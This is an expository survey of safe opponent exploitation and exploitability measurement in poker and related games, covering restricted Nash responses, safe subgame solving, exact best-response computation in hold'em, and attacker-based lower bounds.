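The first player's expected total is 0, the amount equilibrium play guarantees. If the opponent had played Rock in round 2 as predicted, the first player would have won 1, and its allowance would have risen to 3.

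One-card poker also has gifts. A second player who calls a bet with the jack makes one, because calling is certain to lose two chips and folding loses only one. Calling too often with the queen is not a gift, because at equilibrium calling with it earns the same as folding.

### Expected and realised winnings

The allowance is based on expected winnings, and an agent that risked its actual winnings instead would not be safe. Suppose an agent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors plays uniformly in round 1. If it wins, it risks the point by always playing Paper in round 2, and otherwise it plays uniformly again. An opponent who knows this plays Scissors after losing round 1. The agent then finishes with 0 points if it won the first round, an average of 0 if it drew and an average of −1 if it lost. Each case has probability 1/3, so its expected total is −1/3. The total is negative because the agent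 loses back the points it won by luck, which would otherwise offset the points it lost by bad luck.

A guarantee on expected winnings also does not protect a player from bad luck. Uniform play has an expected total of 0 over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with a standard deviation of about 26 points.

A further difficulty in poker is that the agent sees how the opponent played one hand but not how it would have played others. When the cards are shown at the end, Ganzfried and Sandholm assume that the opponent would have played a best response in every situation that did not arise. The allowance then grows only by those of the opponent's losses that can be proved from the observed play.

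### Three ways to spend the allowance

Ganzfried and Sandholm's main algorithms differ in when they use the gifts:

- *Risk What You've Won in Expectation* plays, in every round, the best strategy against the model among those whose exploitability is within the current allowance.
- *Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible* plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model until the allowance covers the exploitability of a full best response. It then switches to that best response for as long as the allowance covers it.
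- *Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation* saves its gifts until they cover a full best response in all the remaining rounds.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, adapted all three algorithms to start from an imperfect strategy. They ran them in an enlarged one-card poker with four bet sizes, against the same four types of opponent that Ganzfried and Sandholm used. The table shows the first player's average winnings in chips per hand over 1,000-hand matches, starting from a near-equilibrium strategy, where the adapted algorithms work almost exactly like the originals. The game value is about −0.056.

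| Opponent | No exploitation | Saving gifts for the end | Full exploitation when possible | Risking expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.239 | 0.321 | 0.445 | 0.583 |
| Equilibrium with small random errors | −0.027 | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.010 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a best response | −0.018 | −0.029 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| Near equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.055 | −0.056 |

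All three algorithms stayed above the game value against the opponent that turned hostile after 100 hands, even though it best-responded to them for the remaining 900. Saving the gifts did worse here than not exploiting at all, because the opponent had stopped playing carelessly long before the end of the match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's original version had shown the same weakness. Risking a little in every round worked best overall, but it requires a harder calculation each time than a plain best response.

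A player who can tolerate a small loss does not need gifts to exploit an opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that in a symmetric zero-sum game a player can keep its total possible loss below a constant, however long the match, and still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds from an opponent who plays badly. Regret minimisation offers similar winnings but risks a loss that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player willing to risk a fixed amount can profit from someone who always plays Rock, but a player who risks nothing can't.

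### Restricted Nash responses

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly is impractical in all but small games. Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response, which is the agent's equilibrium strategy in a modified game, so an ordinary equilibrium-finding algorithm can calculate it. In the modified game, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand with probability p and otherwise plays freely, and the agent is not told which. The restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

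In rock-paper-scissors with a model that always plays Rock, the agent plays uniformly if p is below 1/3, because the free part of the opponent can offset the forced Rocks and make the opponent's overall play uniform. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the agent plays Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3. If p is above 2/3, it always plays Paper.

An agent could also hedge by playing the best response a fraction p of the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. That sounds like the same thing, but it is a worse bargain. At p = 1/2 the two compare as follows:

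| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Winnings if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Best response half the time | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The simple mixture and the restricted Nash response play Paper equally often. But the mixture also plays Scissors a sixth of the time, which loses to the predicted Rock, and it plays Rock less often, though Rock would protect it against an opponent who switches to Scissors. To win 2/3 per round against the model, the mixture would have to be exploitable for 2/3, twice as much as the restricted Nash response.

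Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on a restricted Nash response for the same risk. Let x be the response, m the model, V the game value and ε the exploitability of x. In the modified game, the free part of the opponent best-responds to x and holds it to V − ε. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

p × u(x, m) + (1 − p)(V − ε)

Any other ε-safe strategy x′ would get at least V − ε from the free part of this opponent, so its payoff would be at least p × u(x′, m) + (1 − p)(V − ε). But x is a best response to this opponent, so x′ cannot earn more than x in total, and therefore cannot earn more against the model either. A researcher can vary p to trade winnings against exploitability, and each resulting strategy earns the most possible against the model at its level of exploitability.

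The trade-off was a good one in hold'em. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response was exploitable for about 100 mb/g in their simplified game. The response to A60 won 582 mb/g from A60, compared with 2,170 for the full best response and about a sixth of 582 for the near-equilibrium program. Its largest loss to any other opponent was 45 mb/g, compared with 701 for the full best response. The responses could be exploitable for more than 100 mb/g in real hold'em, because exploitability in the full game can differ from exploitability in the simplified one.

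Robust responses also worked better against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues built an adaptive player that switched among four restricted Nash responses based on its results. It won more against two competition programs it had no model of than the near-equilibrium program did. The same player did poorly against those programs when it used four full best responses instead.

Using a single value of p assumes that the whole model is equally reliable, although an agent usually has plenty of data on common situations and hardly any on rare ones. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009) applies the restriction separately at each information set, binding the opponent more tightly to the model where the data are better. Ganzfried notes that his safe equilibrium, which mixes a hostile opponent with a self-interested one, can extend the idea to general-sum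 games and to several opponents if a model of each opponent replaces the hostile part.

### When the starting strategy is imperfect

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. Poker programs for large games have only approximate ones, usually computed by solving an abstraction, which is a smaller game that merges similar hands or bet sizes. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game value with the payoff that the agent's own starting strategy guarantees. They call an algorithm prime-safe if its expected payoff over the match averages at least that much per round.

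This makes safety easier to achieve but less valuable. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the Rock-leaning player has a guaranteed payoff of −1/4. Against a perfect opponent, who plays uniformly, it earns 0 on average, so its allowance grows by an average of 1/4 per round even though the opponent has made no mistake. A prime-safe algorithm may use up all of that allowance by acting on a bad model of the opponent and end up losing 1/4 per round, whereas uniform play would have lost nothing.

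The two floors can differ widely, as Jeary and Turrini's results show. In the game with four bet sizes, a strategy they had calculated for a single bet size guaranteed only −0.297 chips per hand, compared with a game value of −0.056. Against the opponent that turned hostile after 100 hands, risking expected winnings improved this strategy's result from −0.223 to −0.155. The improved result satisfied prime-safety by a wide margin but was still about 0.1 below the game value.

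The lower guarantee can even look like an advantage. In a version with six cards, an agent that started from a strategy for three cards won 0.481 per hand from the random opponent by risking its expected winnings, while an agent that started near equilibrium won 0.270. The poorer strategy's lower guarantee allowed the agent to risk more, and the random opponent did not exploit those risks.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a similar standard, called adaptation safety, in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*. An agent may adapt to its opponent as long as its new strategy is no more exploitable than the one it began with. This kind of standard also suits games with three or more players, which have no game value to use as a floor. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) studies such games.

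### Safe subgame solving

A program can also use its starting strategy as a reference when it refines its play during a game. Many poker programs calculate a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and then, during a hand, recalculate the part still to be played (the subgame) in more detail. With hidden cards, this can make the strategy worse, because the opponent's earlier choices depend on what the program will do later.

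One-card poker shows the danger. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling and folding earn the same on average if the first player bluffs at the equilibrium rate, so a program that solves only this part of the game may settle on always folding. At equilibrium, the second player calls with the queen a third of the time, and the first player loses an average of one chip by bluffing with the jack, the same as by checking and folding to any bet. Against a player who always folds the queen, the bluff loses only half a chip on average, so the first player should bluff with every jack.

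Safe subgame solving prevents this by adding a constraint for each hand the opponent might hold. With that hand, the opponent must not earn more from entering the subgame than they would against the original strategy. The whole strategy is then no more exploitable than before. "Always fold the queen" violates the constraint for the jack because it raises the payoff of an opponent holding that card from −1 to −1/2.

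*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) relaxes the constraints by using gifts within a single hand. If the opponent could have earned more by choosing differently earlier, the agent can safely give back some of that difference in the subgame. But one mistake may lead to several subgames, depending on the cards that follow, and the total given back across them must not exceed the original gift.

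The paper also tests what happens if a program ignores that limit. In most of the games tested, inflating the gifts lowered exploitability, since a program seldom uses a whole gift in every subgame. In one game the best factor was about 1,000, but a factor of 100,000 gave a worse result than using no gifts. Ignoring the limit can help in practice, but then no theorem limits how much the program might lose through a mistake.

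As with prime-safety, the protection is only relative. A program that starts with a strategy exploitable for 300 mb/g and solves every subgame safely may still be exploitable for 300 mb/g.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

The methods so far are safe because of how they construct a response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead measure the exploitability of every new strategy before the agent may use it. The user sets a budget, such as 0.15 chips per hand. The agent begins with near-equilibrium play and changes its strategy only between hands.

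The main test game is Leduc poker. To find the opponent's habits, the agent first sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 pools by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise, and records how often the opponent takes each action in each pool. For each of the 30 resulting frequencies, it keeps a confidence interval that remains valid however often the agent checks it. The intervals are wide enough that, if the opponent's strategy is fixed, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%. The agent treats a habit as confirmed only when its whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency.

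The agent then builds a cautious model of the opponent. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 0.30, for example, and the interval for the opponent's frequency runs from 0.45 to 0.65, the agent assumes the opponent raises with frequency 0.45, the value in the interval closest to equilibrium. Where it has not confirmed a deviation, it assumes the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy.

The agent uses this model to calculate a restricted response, in the variant that constrains the opponent separately at each information set. It chooses p from seven values between 0 and 0.9. At each of six checkpoints in an 800-hand match, it can raise p by at most two steps, and it lowers p if the current value no longer fits the budget.

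Before the agent plays a candidate strategy, the program calculates an exact best response to it in the original game. If the candidate's exploitability is above the budget, the program discards it. Otherwise, the agent plays the strategy unchanged until the next checkpoint. The check does not use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above the budget. This holds even against an opponent who knows the agent's strategy.

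Calculating exploitability requires the game value, which Li and Huang estimate from a long run of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. If the estimate is off by at most η, a strategy that appears to stay within a budget of 0.15 may lose up to 0.15 + η per hand. An error of 0.002 would make the true limit 0.152.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's gift-based agent is guaranteed at least the game value in expectation over the match, whereas Li and Huang's may fall short by 0.15 chips in every hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands. But Li and Huang's agent can act on a confirmed habit before the opponent has made any gifts.

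### Results in Leduc poker

Li and Huang tested their method against 24 artificial opponents. Half played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two blatant blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from it at every decision. The table gives the average gain over the game value in the last fifth of each match, in chips per hand, and the highest exploitability of any strategy the agent used.

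| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof of profit, then best-respond fully | 0.034 | Not measured |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

With the same model of the opponent, the simple mixture won slightly more than Li and Huang's method, 0.227 against 0.209, but at one point it was exploitable for 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget. Many actions in an equilibrium strategy earn the same against equilibrium play, so even a tiny deviation in the model can make a best response always choose one of them. Playing such an extreme strategy half the time only halves its exploitability. In a separate test with perfect models, the full best response to the mildest opponent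 was the most exploitable of those Li and Huang plotted, at 3.01.

Most of the protection in this comparison came from the restricted response rather than the check. With p fixed at 0.5 and no check, the response won 0.193 and happened to stay under the budget. A fixed p usually works, but a developer needs the check to enforce the limit. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing p at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, 65% over the budget.

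The limit also greatly reduces winnings. Li and Huang's method won about 18% of what an exact best response to the true opponents would have won. On the smaller set, raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the gain from 0.160 to 0.234.

### The adversarial audit

Li and Huang attacked the method with three adaptive opponents. One calculated a new best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. Another posed as a weak player until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The third played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. The audit covered 12,000 hands in each of three games: Leduc poker, Leduc poker with five card ranks instead of three, and a small version of Liar's Dice, in which players bid on hidden dice.

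In all 36,000 hands, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the exploitability measured beforehand by more than 0.005, the allowance for numerical error. The largest expected loss in Leduc poker was 0.0633 per hand, equal to the measured exploitability of the strategy used. The agent lost an average of 0.009 per hand to the opponent that posed as weak. When Li and Huang removed the budget, the same opponent won 1.25 per hand, and the constant best responder won 1.79.

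A clean audit is mathematically expected, since no opponent can win more than an exact best response does, so it mainly shows that the program contains no serious errors. The comparison without the budget is more informative about the danger, because it shows how much a deceptive opponent can win from an agent that relies on its model.

The check takes very little time. In Leduc poker the best-response calculation took 3 milliseconds on a single processor thread, while calculating the candidate strategy took 6.6 seconds. In Leduc with five ranks the times were 12 milliseconds and 35 seconds.

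### Small mistakes take a long time to confirm

The method was limited mainly by a lack of data. Li and Huang estimate that confirming even a substantial mistake, such as taking an action 28% of the time instead of the correct 10%, takes on the order of 1,000 observations of that kind of decision. A match of 800 hands provided between 40 and 155 observations per pool. Of the 12 opponents that deviated slightly everywhere, the method exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In Leduc with five ranks, it confirmed deviations in none of 12 opponents after 800 hands, one after 2,400 and four after 5,000.

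Large mistakes can also go undetected if they occur in rare situations. Li and Huang constructed three opponents for the five-rank game that would lose at least 1.30 chips per hand to an exact best response. The method won nothing from them in 800 hands because the agent's equilibrium play seldom led to the situation where they blundered.

An agent might therefore have to take some risk to learn. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of an opponent's hidden behaviour a poker player can reveal while keeping its own expected payoff above a floor, given that folded cards are never shown. Opponents who change their habits make the problem harder, because old observations then make the agent's model of them inaccurate. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) studies adaptation to such changes within a limited risk budget.

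Li and Huang's guarantee also requires a game small enough to compute an exact best response over the whole game tree. Their version of Leduc poker has 288 information sets, and the five-rank game has 780. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. In a game that large, a program could check candidate strategies against an approximate best response, but it might approve a strategy whose worst weakness the approximation missed. Li and Huang leave a reliable check for games of that size to future work.

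## Exact calculation of exploitability in large games

To calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly, a program finds a best response to it and compares what the responder earns with the game value. This takes one pass through the game tree for each seat. Until 2011, even one pass took too long for any form of poker that people play, so researchers judged poker programs mainly by their match results.

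### Walking through the game tree

Suppose the first player in one-card poker always bets the king, always checks the queen and bluffs with the jack half the time. If the second player bets after a check, the first player folds the jack and calls with the queen two-thirds of the time. This would be an equilibrium strategy if the first player bluffed with the jack only a third of the time.

To find the second player's best response, a program works down the tree and back up:

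1. On the way down, it multiplies the probability of the deal by the probabilities of the first player's choices so far. Each of the six deals has probability 1/6, so the first player holds the jack against a queen and bets it with probability 1/12.
2. At each ending, it multiplies this probability by the second player's payoff.
3. On the way back up, it adds these results together. At each of the second player's information sets, it keeps a separate total for each action, covering every card the first player might hold, and chooses the action with the higher total.

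The table shows the totals in chips. The figures in brackets are the probabilities from step 1.

| Second player's card | First player's action | First player's possible cards | Check or fold | Bet or call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check | Queen (6/36) | −6/36 | −6/36 |
| Jack | Bet | King (6/36) | −6/36 | −12/36 |
| Queen | Check | Jack (3/36) | 3/36 | 3/36 |
| Queen | Bet | Jack (3/36) or king (6/36) | −9/36 | −6/36 |
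| King | Check | Jack (3/36) or queen (6/36) | 9/36 | 13/36 |
| King | Bet | Jack (3/36) | −3/36 | 6/36 |

Choosing the better action in each row gives a total of 4/36, so the best response earns 1/9 of a chip per hand. Optimal play by both sides would give the second player 1/18, so the first player's strategy is exploitable for 1/18, or about 0.056 chips per hand. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling beats folding because the first player bluffs too often.

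The walk visits every state of the game once. One-card poker has 54 states after the deal, because each of the six deals leads to four decision points and five endings. Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a computer checking three billion states per second would need ten years to visit them all.

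### Making the walk faster

Johanson and colleagues shortened the calculation while keeping it exact. The biggest speedup came from traversing a public tree, which branches only on what both players can see, namely the betting and the shared cards. In one-card poker this tree has nine points instead of 54. At each point the program passes down a list of probabilities, one for each hand the fixed player might hold, and returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold.

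A hold'em player has one of 1,326 two-card hands. The ordinary tree walk repeats the lookup of the fixed player's strategy for each hand the responder might have, even though the fixed player cannot see that hand and so acts the same way against all of them. Walking the public tree takes one lookup for all of these hands. Lookups can be slow because a strategy may fill many gigabytes of disk, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

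They also found a quicker way to evaluate the endings. Once all five shared cards are showing, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. The program instead sorts the hands by strength and works upwards from the weakest, keeping running totals of the probability that the fixed player holds a weaker hand and the probability that they hold a stronger one. If these totals are 0.6 and 0.3 and the winner gains 4 big blinds, the responder's hand is worth 4 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 1.2 big blinds.

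The running totals need a correction because two players cannot hold the same card. The program subtracts the probabilities of all hands that contain either of the responder's cards. This subtracts one hand twice, the one that contains both cards, so the program adds its probability back once. The evaluation gives the same answer as comparing every pair of hands and runs 7.7 times faster.

Suit symmetry reduces the computation further. A two of hearts is equivalent to a two of spades until the shared cards favour one suit, so the program evaluates one version of each equivalent deal and multiplies the result by the number of versions. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, but the result is exact only if the fixed player also treats equivalent cards alike.

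Finally, Johanson and colleagues split the tree at the start of the second betting round. Seven betting sequences, 1,755 distinct sets of shared cards and two seats give 24,570 parts, which separate processors can work on at the same time. Each part took about 4.5 minutes, and the whole calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

### How exploitable the poker programs were

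A player who always folds loses 750 mb/g, the average of the two forced bets. Johanson and colleagues found that always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mb/g and always raising for 3,698, so both are more exploitable than always folding. The figure for always raising matched an independent calculation posted on a poker forum in 2007. For comparison, human professionals commonly treat winning 50 mb/g as the minimum target for a good player.

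The researchers then measured seven entrants to the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition with the help of the programs' developers. The table also includes results against two of the winners, taken from Johanson's thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016). All figures are in mb/g, and the match results have margins of error of 2 to 6.

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO |
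|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 | 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 | 9 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 | 1 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | 7 |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 | −32 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 | – |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 | −125 |

Rockhopper ranked first, although it was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO won the bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all entrants. It was designed to win more from weak opponents, even though this made it more exploitable, rather than to approximate an equilibrium.

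A program's exploitability is at least as large as its loss to any one opponent, but it can be much larger. GGValuta lost 7 mb/g to Rockhopper, while a best response would have beaten it by 237 mb/g. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent could win even the 135 mb/g available against Hyperborean.IRO without already knowing its whole strategy.

Exploitability and competition results agreed better in 2012. Johanson measured four entrants to that year's competition and found that Slumbot was the least exploitable, at 91 mb/g. Slumbot also won both the elimination and bankroll events.

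### Overfitting to an abstraction

Most of these programs got their strategies by solving abstractions that merge similar hands. Their developers assumed that a more detailed abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy. In 2009 Kevin Waugh and others had found that adding detail sometimes made the strategy much more exploitable in a toy poker game. In limit hold'em, however, Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies for all four kinds they tested at several sizes, though with diminishing returns.

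Johanson and colleagues also found that as a program spent longer solving an abstraction, its strategy became steadily less exploitable within the abstraction, but its exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They compare this to overfitting, in which a machine-learning system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports exploitability in the full game for two abstractions of about the same size. It fell to 277 mb/g and then rose to 305 in one, and fell to 241 and then rose to 289 in the other. Both low points came within the first hour of computing. A developer who watched only the score in the abstraction would have kept going and ended up with a more exploitable strategy.

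A strategy can overfit to the abstraction because the opponent it trains against must also treat merged hands alike, while a real opponent can tell them apart. Johanson and colleagues therefore used the abstraction only for the player they were training and let the opponent play the full game. The opponent plays a best response in each round of training, so lowering its winnings directly lowers exploitability.

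In each round, the program draws one set of shared cards and calculates the best response only for the part of the game that follows them, because a complete best response would take 76 processor-days per round. The opponent learns to play the earlier part by counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method that had produced the original strategies.

This brought exploitability down from 305 to 93 mb/g in one abstraction and from 289 to 61 in the other, without making either abstraction larger. Much of the earlier exploitability had therefore come from the training method rather than the loss of detail. The method also produced a strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk that was exploitable for 218 mb/g, a lower figure than for five of the seven programs from 2010.

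However, the new strategies lost to the old ones from the same abstractions by about 17 to 26 mb/g. Each old strategy was close to an equilibrium within its abstraction, so it should not lose to any other strategy the abstraction allows. The new strategies won less against such opponents but were better protected against the much wider range of opponents in the full game.

### Solving limit hold'em

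With an abstraction of 5.8 billion information sets, the improved training method reduced exploitability to 41 mb/g, and later to 37. Johanson then ran it on a larger abstraction that kept every meaningful distinction between hands until the final betting round. This took about two terabytes of memory and reduced exploitability to 26.6 mb/g. He concluded that abstractions of that size would not bring it down to 1 mb/g, the level at which he and his colleagues would consider the game solved.

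This level is based on a hypothetical player who plays a perfect best response for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. The player would complete about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result over that lifetime has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mb/g. At the usual 95% confidence level, the player could not distinguish an edge below about 1.05 mb/g from luck.

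Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, announced a strategy that met this standard. According to Johanson, whose thesis reprints the paper, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mb/g, and the team confirmed this with the 2011 method. They merged only equivalent suits, which left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, using 900 core-years and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

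Their algorithm, CFR+, is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that never lets an action's running total of regret fall below zero. An action that has done badly for a long time can therefore come back into use as soon as it does well. The strategies from the final round of training were less exploitable than the average over all rounds, so the team discarded the average. In the ordinary algorithm, only the average is guaranteed to approach equilibrium.

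The exact best responses also bound the value of the game. The dealer's strategy guarantees the dealer at least 87.7 mb/g, and the other player's strategy holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mb/g, so the value lies between these two figures. The gap of about 2 mb/g is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities.

Limit hold'em was the first competitively played game with hidden information to be solved in this sense. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, is still far too large for the same calculation.

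### Larger test games

Most new algorithms are tested only on games smaller than limit hold'em. Many papers report exact exploitability only for games such as Leduc poker, which has a few hundred information sets. Rudolph and colleagues object that success in such small games depends on playing very precisely in a few recurring situations. In a large game, an agent must play well in a vast number of situations it never encountered in training.

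They therefore wrote and released programs that calculate exact exploitability for five larger games. In Liar's Dice, each player has two five-sided dice and bids on the dice of both players. The other four games use nine-cell boards, and the players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

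| Game | States | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Each evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The programs save memory by computing payoffs as needed instead of storing the whole game tree. For the board games, they also divide the work among processor threads after the first two moves. At this speed, one machine could score 7,000 strategies in about a week or less. In 2011, evaluating a single limit hold'em strategy took a day on 72 processors.

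This speed made Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of seven algorithms practical. In each game, they tried 50 settings per algorithm and trained three agents with each setting. They then trained ten new agents with each of the algorithm's five best settings for that game, so that a lucky early run could not decide the result. The 7,000 runs used over 345,000 processor-hours.

Three simple algorithms, PPO, PPG and MMD, had the lowest exploitability. Researchers had often dismissed PPO and similar general-purpose methods as unsuitable for games with hidden information. R-NaD, a more specialised method of the same kind, sometimes matched the top three but usually did worse, as did NFSP, which learns best responses to an average of past play. PSRO, which builds up a collection of best responses, found exact equilibria in some Dark Hex runs but did poorly in most other games. ESCHER, which is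 based on counterfactual regret minimisation, was uncompetitive in all five games.

These results do not show that the older approaches are inferior in general. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one algorithm based on each, although dozens of variants exist. They also stopped training after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested all the algorithms were still improving. But because exploitability does not depend on a pool of opponents, anyone who trains a better variant can compare its score directly with theirs.

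### Scoring abstractions and search programs

Researchers also use exact best responses to compare abstractions. In *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), a language model reads a description of a game and proposes features that should affect how to play a hand, such as how easily a later card could make it lose. The model scores every hand on each feature, and a standard clustering method groups the hands. A solver then finds a strategy that treats all hands in a group alike, and an exact best response measures the strategy's exploitability in the original game, where the opponent can tell the hands apart.

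Li and Huang tested the language model's abstraction on two endgames from no-limit hold'em, with one shared card still to come. They compared it with the common method of grouping hands by their average chance of winning. With 20 groups, the language model's abstraction was on average 28% more exploitable than the standard one. With 50 groups it was 22% less exploitable, and with 100 groups 62% less. Extra groups help the standard method little because it cannot separate a reliable hand from a risky one with the same average chance of winning.

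A stronger conventional method, which also considers how much a hand's strength depends on the last card, did better. With 50 groups it was exploitable for 0.5% and 2.5% of the pot in the two endgames, compared with 1.4% and 4.8% for the language model's abstraction. The language model's gains came with GPT-5.5. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-32B, the abstractions were about two and four times as exploitable as the standard ones at 100 groups.

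Language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, so Li and Huang also invented a betting game about vehicles crossing unknown terrain. Given only the rules, GPT-5.5 produced abstractions that were 8% to 34% less exploitable than those based on average distance travelled, and about as good as those from the stronger conventional method.

The hold'em scores cover only play from the start of each endgame, so they do not measure how exploitable a program would be over a complete hand of no-limit hold'em.

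Programs that search before each move are harder to evaluate because they have no stored strategy to look up. Calculating their exploitability exactly requires finding out what they would do at every information set. Li and colleagues, whose language-model system evolves search programs for many games, did this for one-card poker, Leduc poker and a small version of Liar's Dice. They had not used exploitability to select the programs, so it served as an independent test.

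The test exposed a weakness in how the programs modelled their opponents. One evolved component estimates an opponent's hidden cards or dice from its actions. Adding this component raised average exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Such estimates can help against ordinary opponents, but a best-responding opponent can act in ways that make the estimates wrong.

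In larger games, researchers often have to rely on match results. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, trained an agent that learns a simplified model of a game and uses it to plan. They tested it on Goofspiel, where players bid for prizes with numbered cards. With five cards per player, they could calculate exact exploitability and show that planning made the agent less exploitable than R-NaD, provided the model was detailed enough. With 10 to 15 cards, they could only report that the agent won 54% to 80% of its games against R-NaD. Those win rates show that planning helped against one opponent, but they give no upper limit on what a best response could win.

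## Estimating exploitability with search and trained opponents

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers look for any opponent that beats the strategy they are testing. Suppose an opponent wins an average of 5 chips per hand from a fixed poker program when the two alternate seats. A best response would win at least as much, so the program's exploitability, averaged over the seats, is at least 5 chips per hand. This lower bound holds however the opponent chooses its moves. If the opponent loses, the program may still be exploitable, because a better opponent might win.

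The same reasoning applies to win rates. Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1. An attacker that plays each colour equally often and wins 97% of its games scores 0.94 on average, so the exploitability of the program it beats is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An attacker that wins 40% of its games averages −0.2, which is less than the 0 that the program would average against a copy of itself, so the result gives no positive lower bound on exploitability.

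The easiest attackers to obtain are programs that already exist. An agent's within-population exploitability is its loss to the most successful opponent in a fixed pool. Lanctot and colleagues used this measure in their rock-paper-scissors tests, where it was about a quarter lower than what newly trained opponents could win.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an attacker for two-player no-limit hold'em that needs no training. Their method, local best response, keeps track of the hands the program might hold and looks one action ahead:

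1. At the start of a hand, give the same probability to every pair of cards the program could hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take this action with it. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. On the attacker's turn, calculate the expected winnings from calling and from each bet on a fixed list. Assume that the program may fold to the bet, but that otherwise nobody bets again.
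4. Choose the option with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is above zero.

In step 2, if the program raises 60% of the time with a pair of aces and 20% of the time with a pair of twos, a raise makes aces three times as likely as twos. For step 3, suppose the pot holds 4 big blinds and the attacker would win a showdown with probability 0.4. Checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 big blinds. If the attacker bets 4 big blinds, the program folds 60% of the time, but the attacker beats only a quarter of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4) = 2 big blinds, so the attacker bets.

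The attacker needs the program's probabilities for every hand the program might hold, but it never sees the program's actual cards. It plays by the rules of poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

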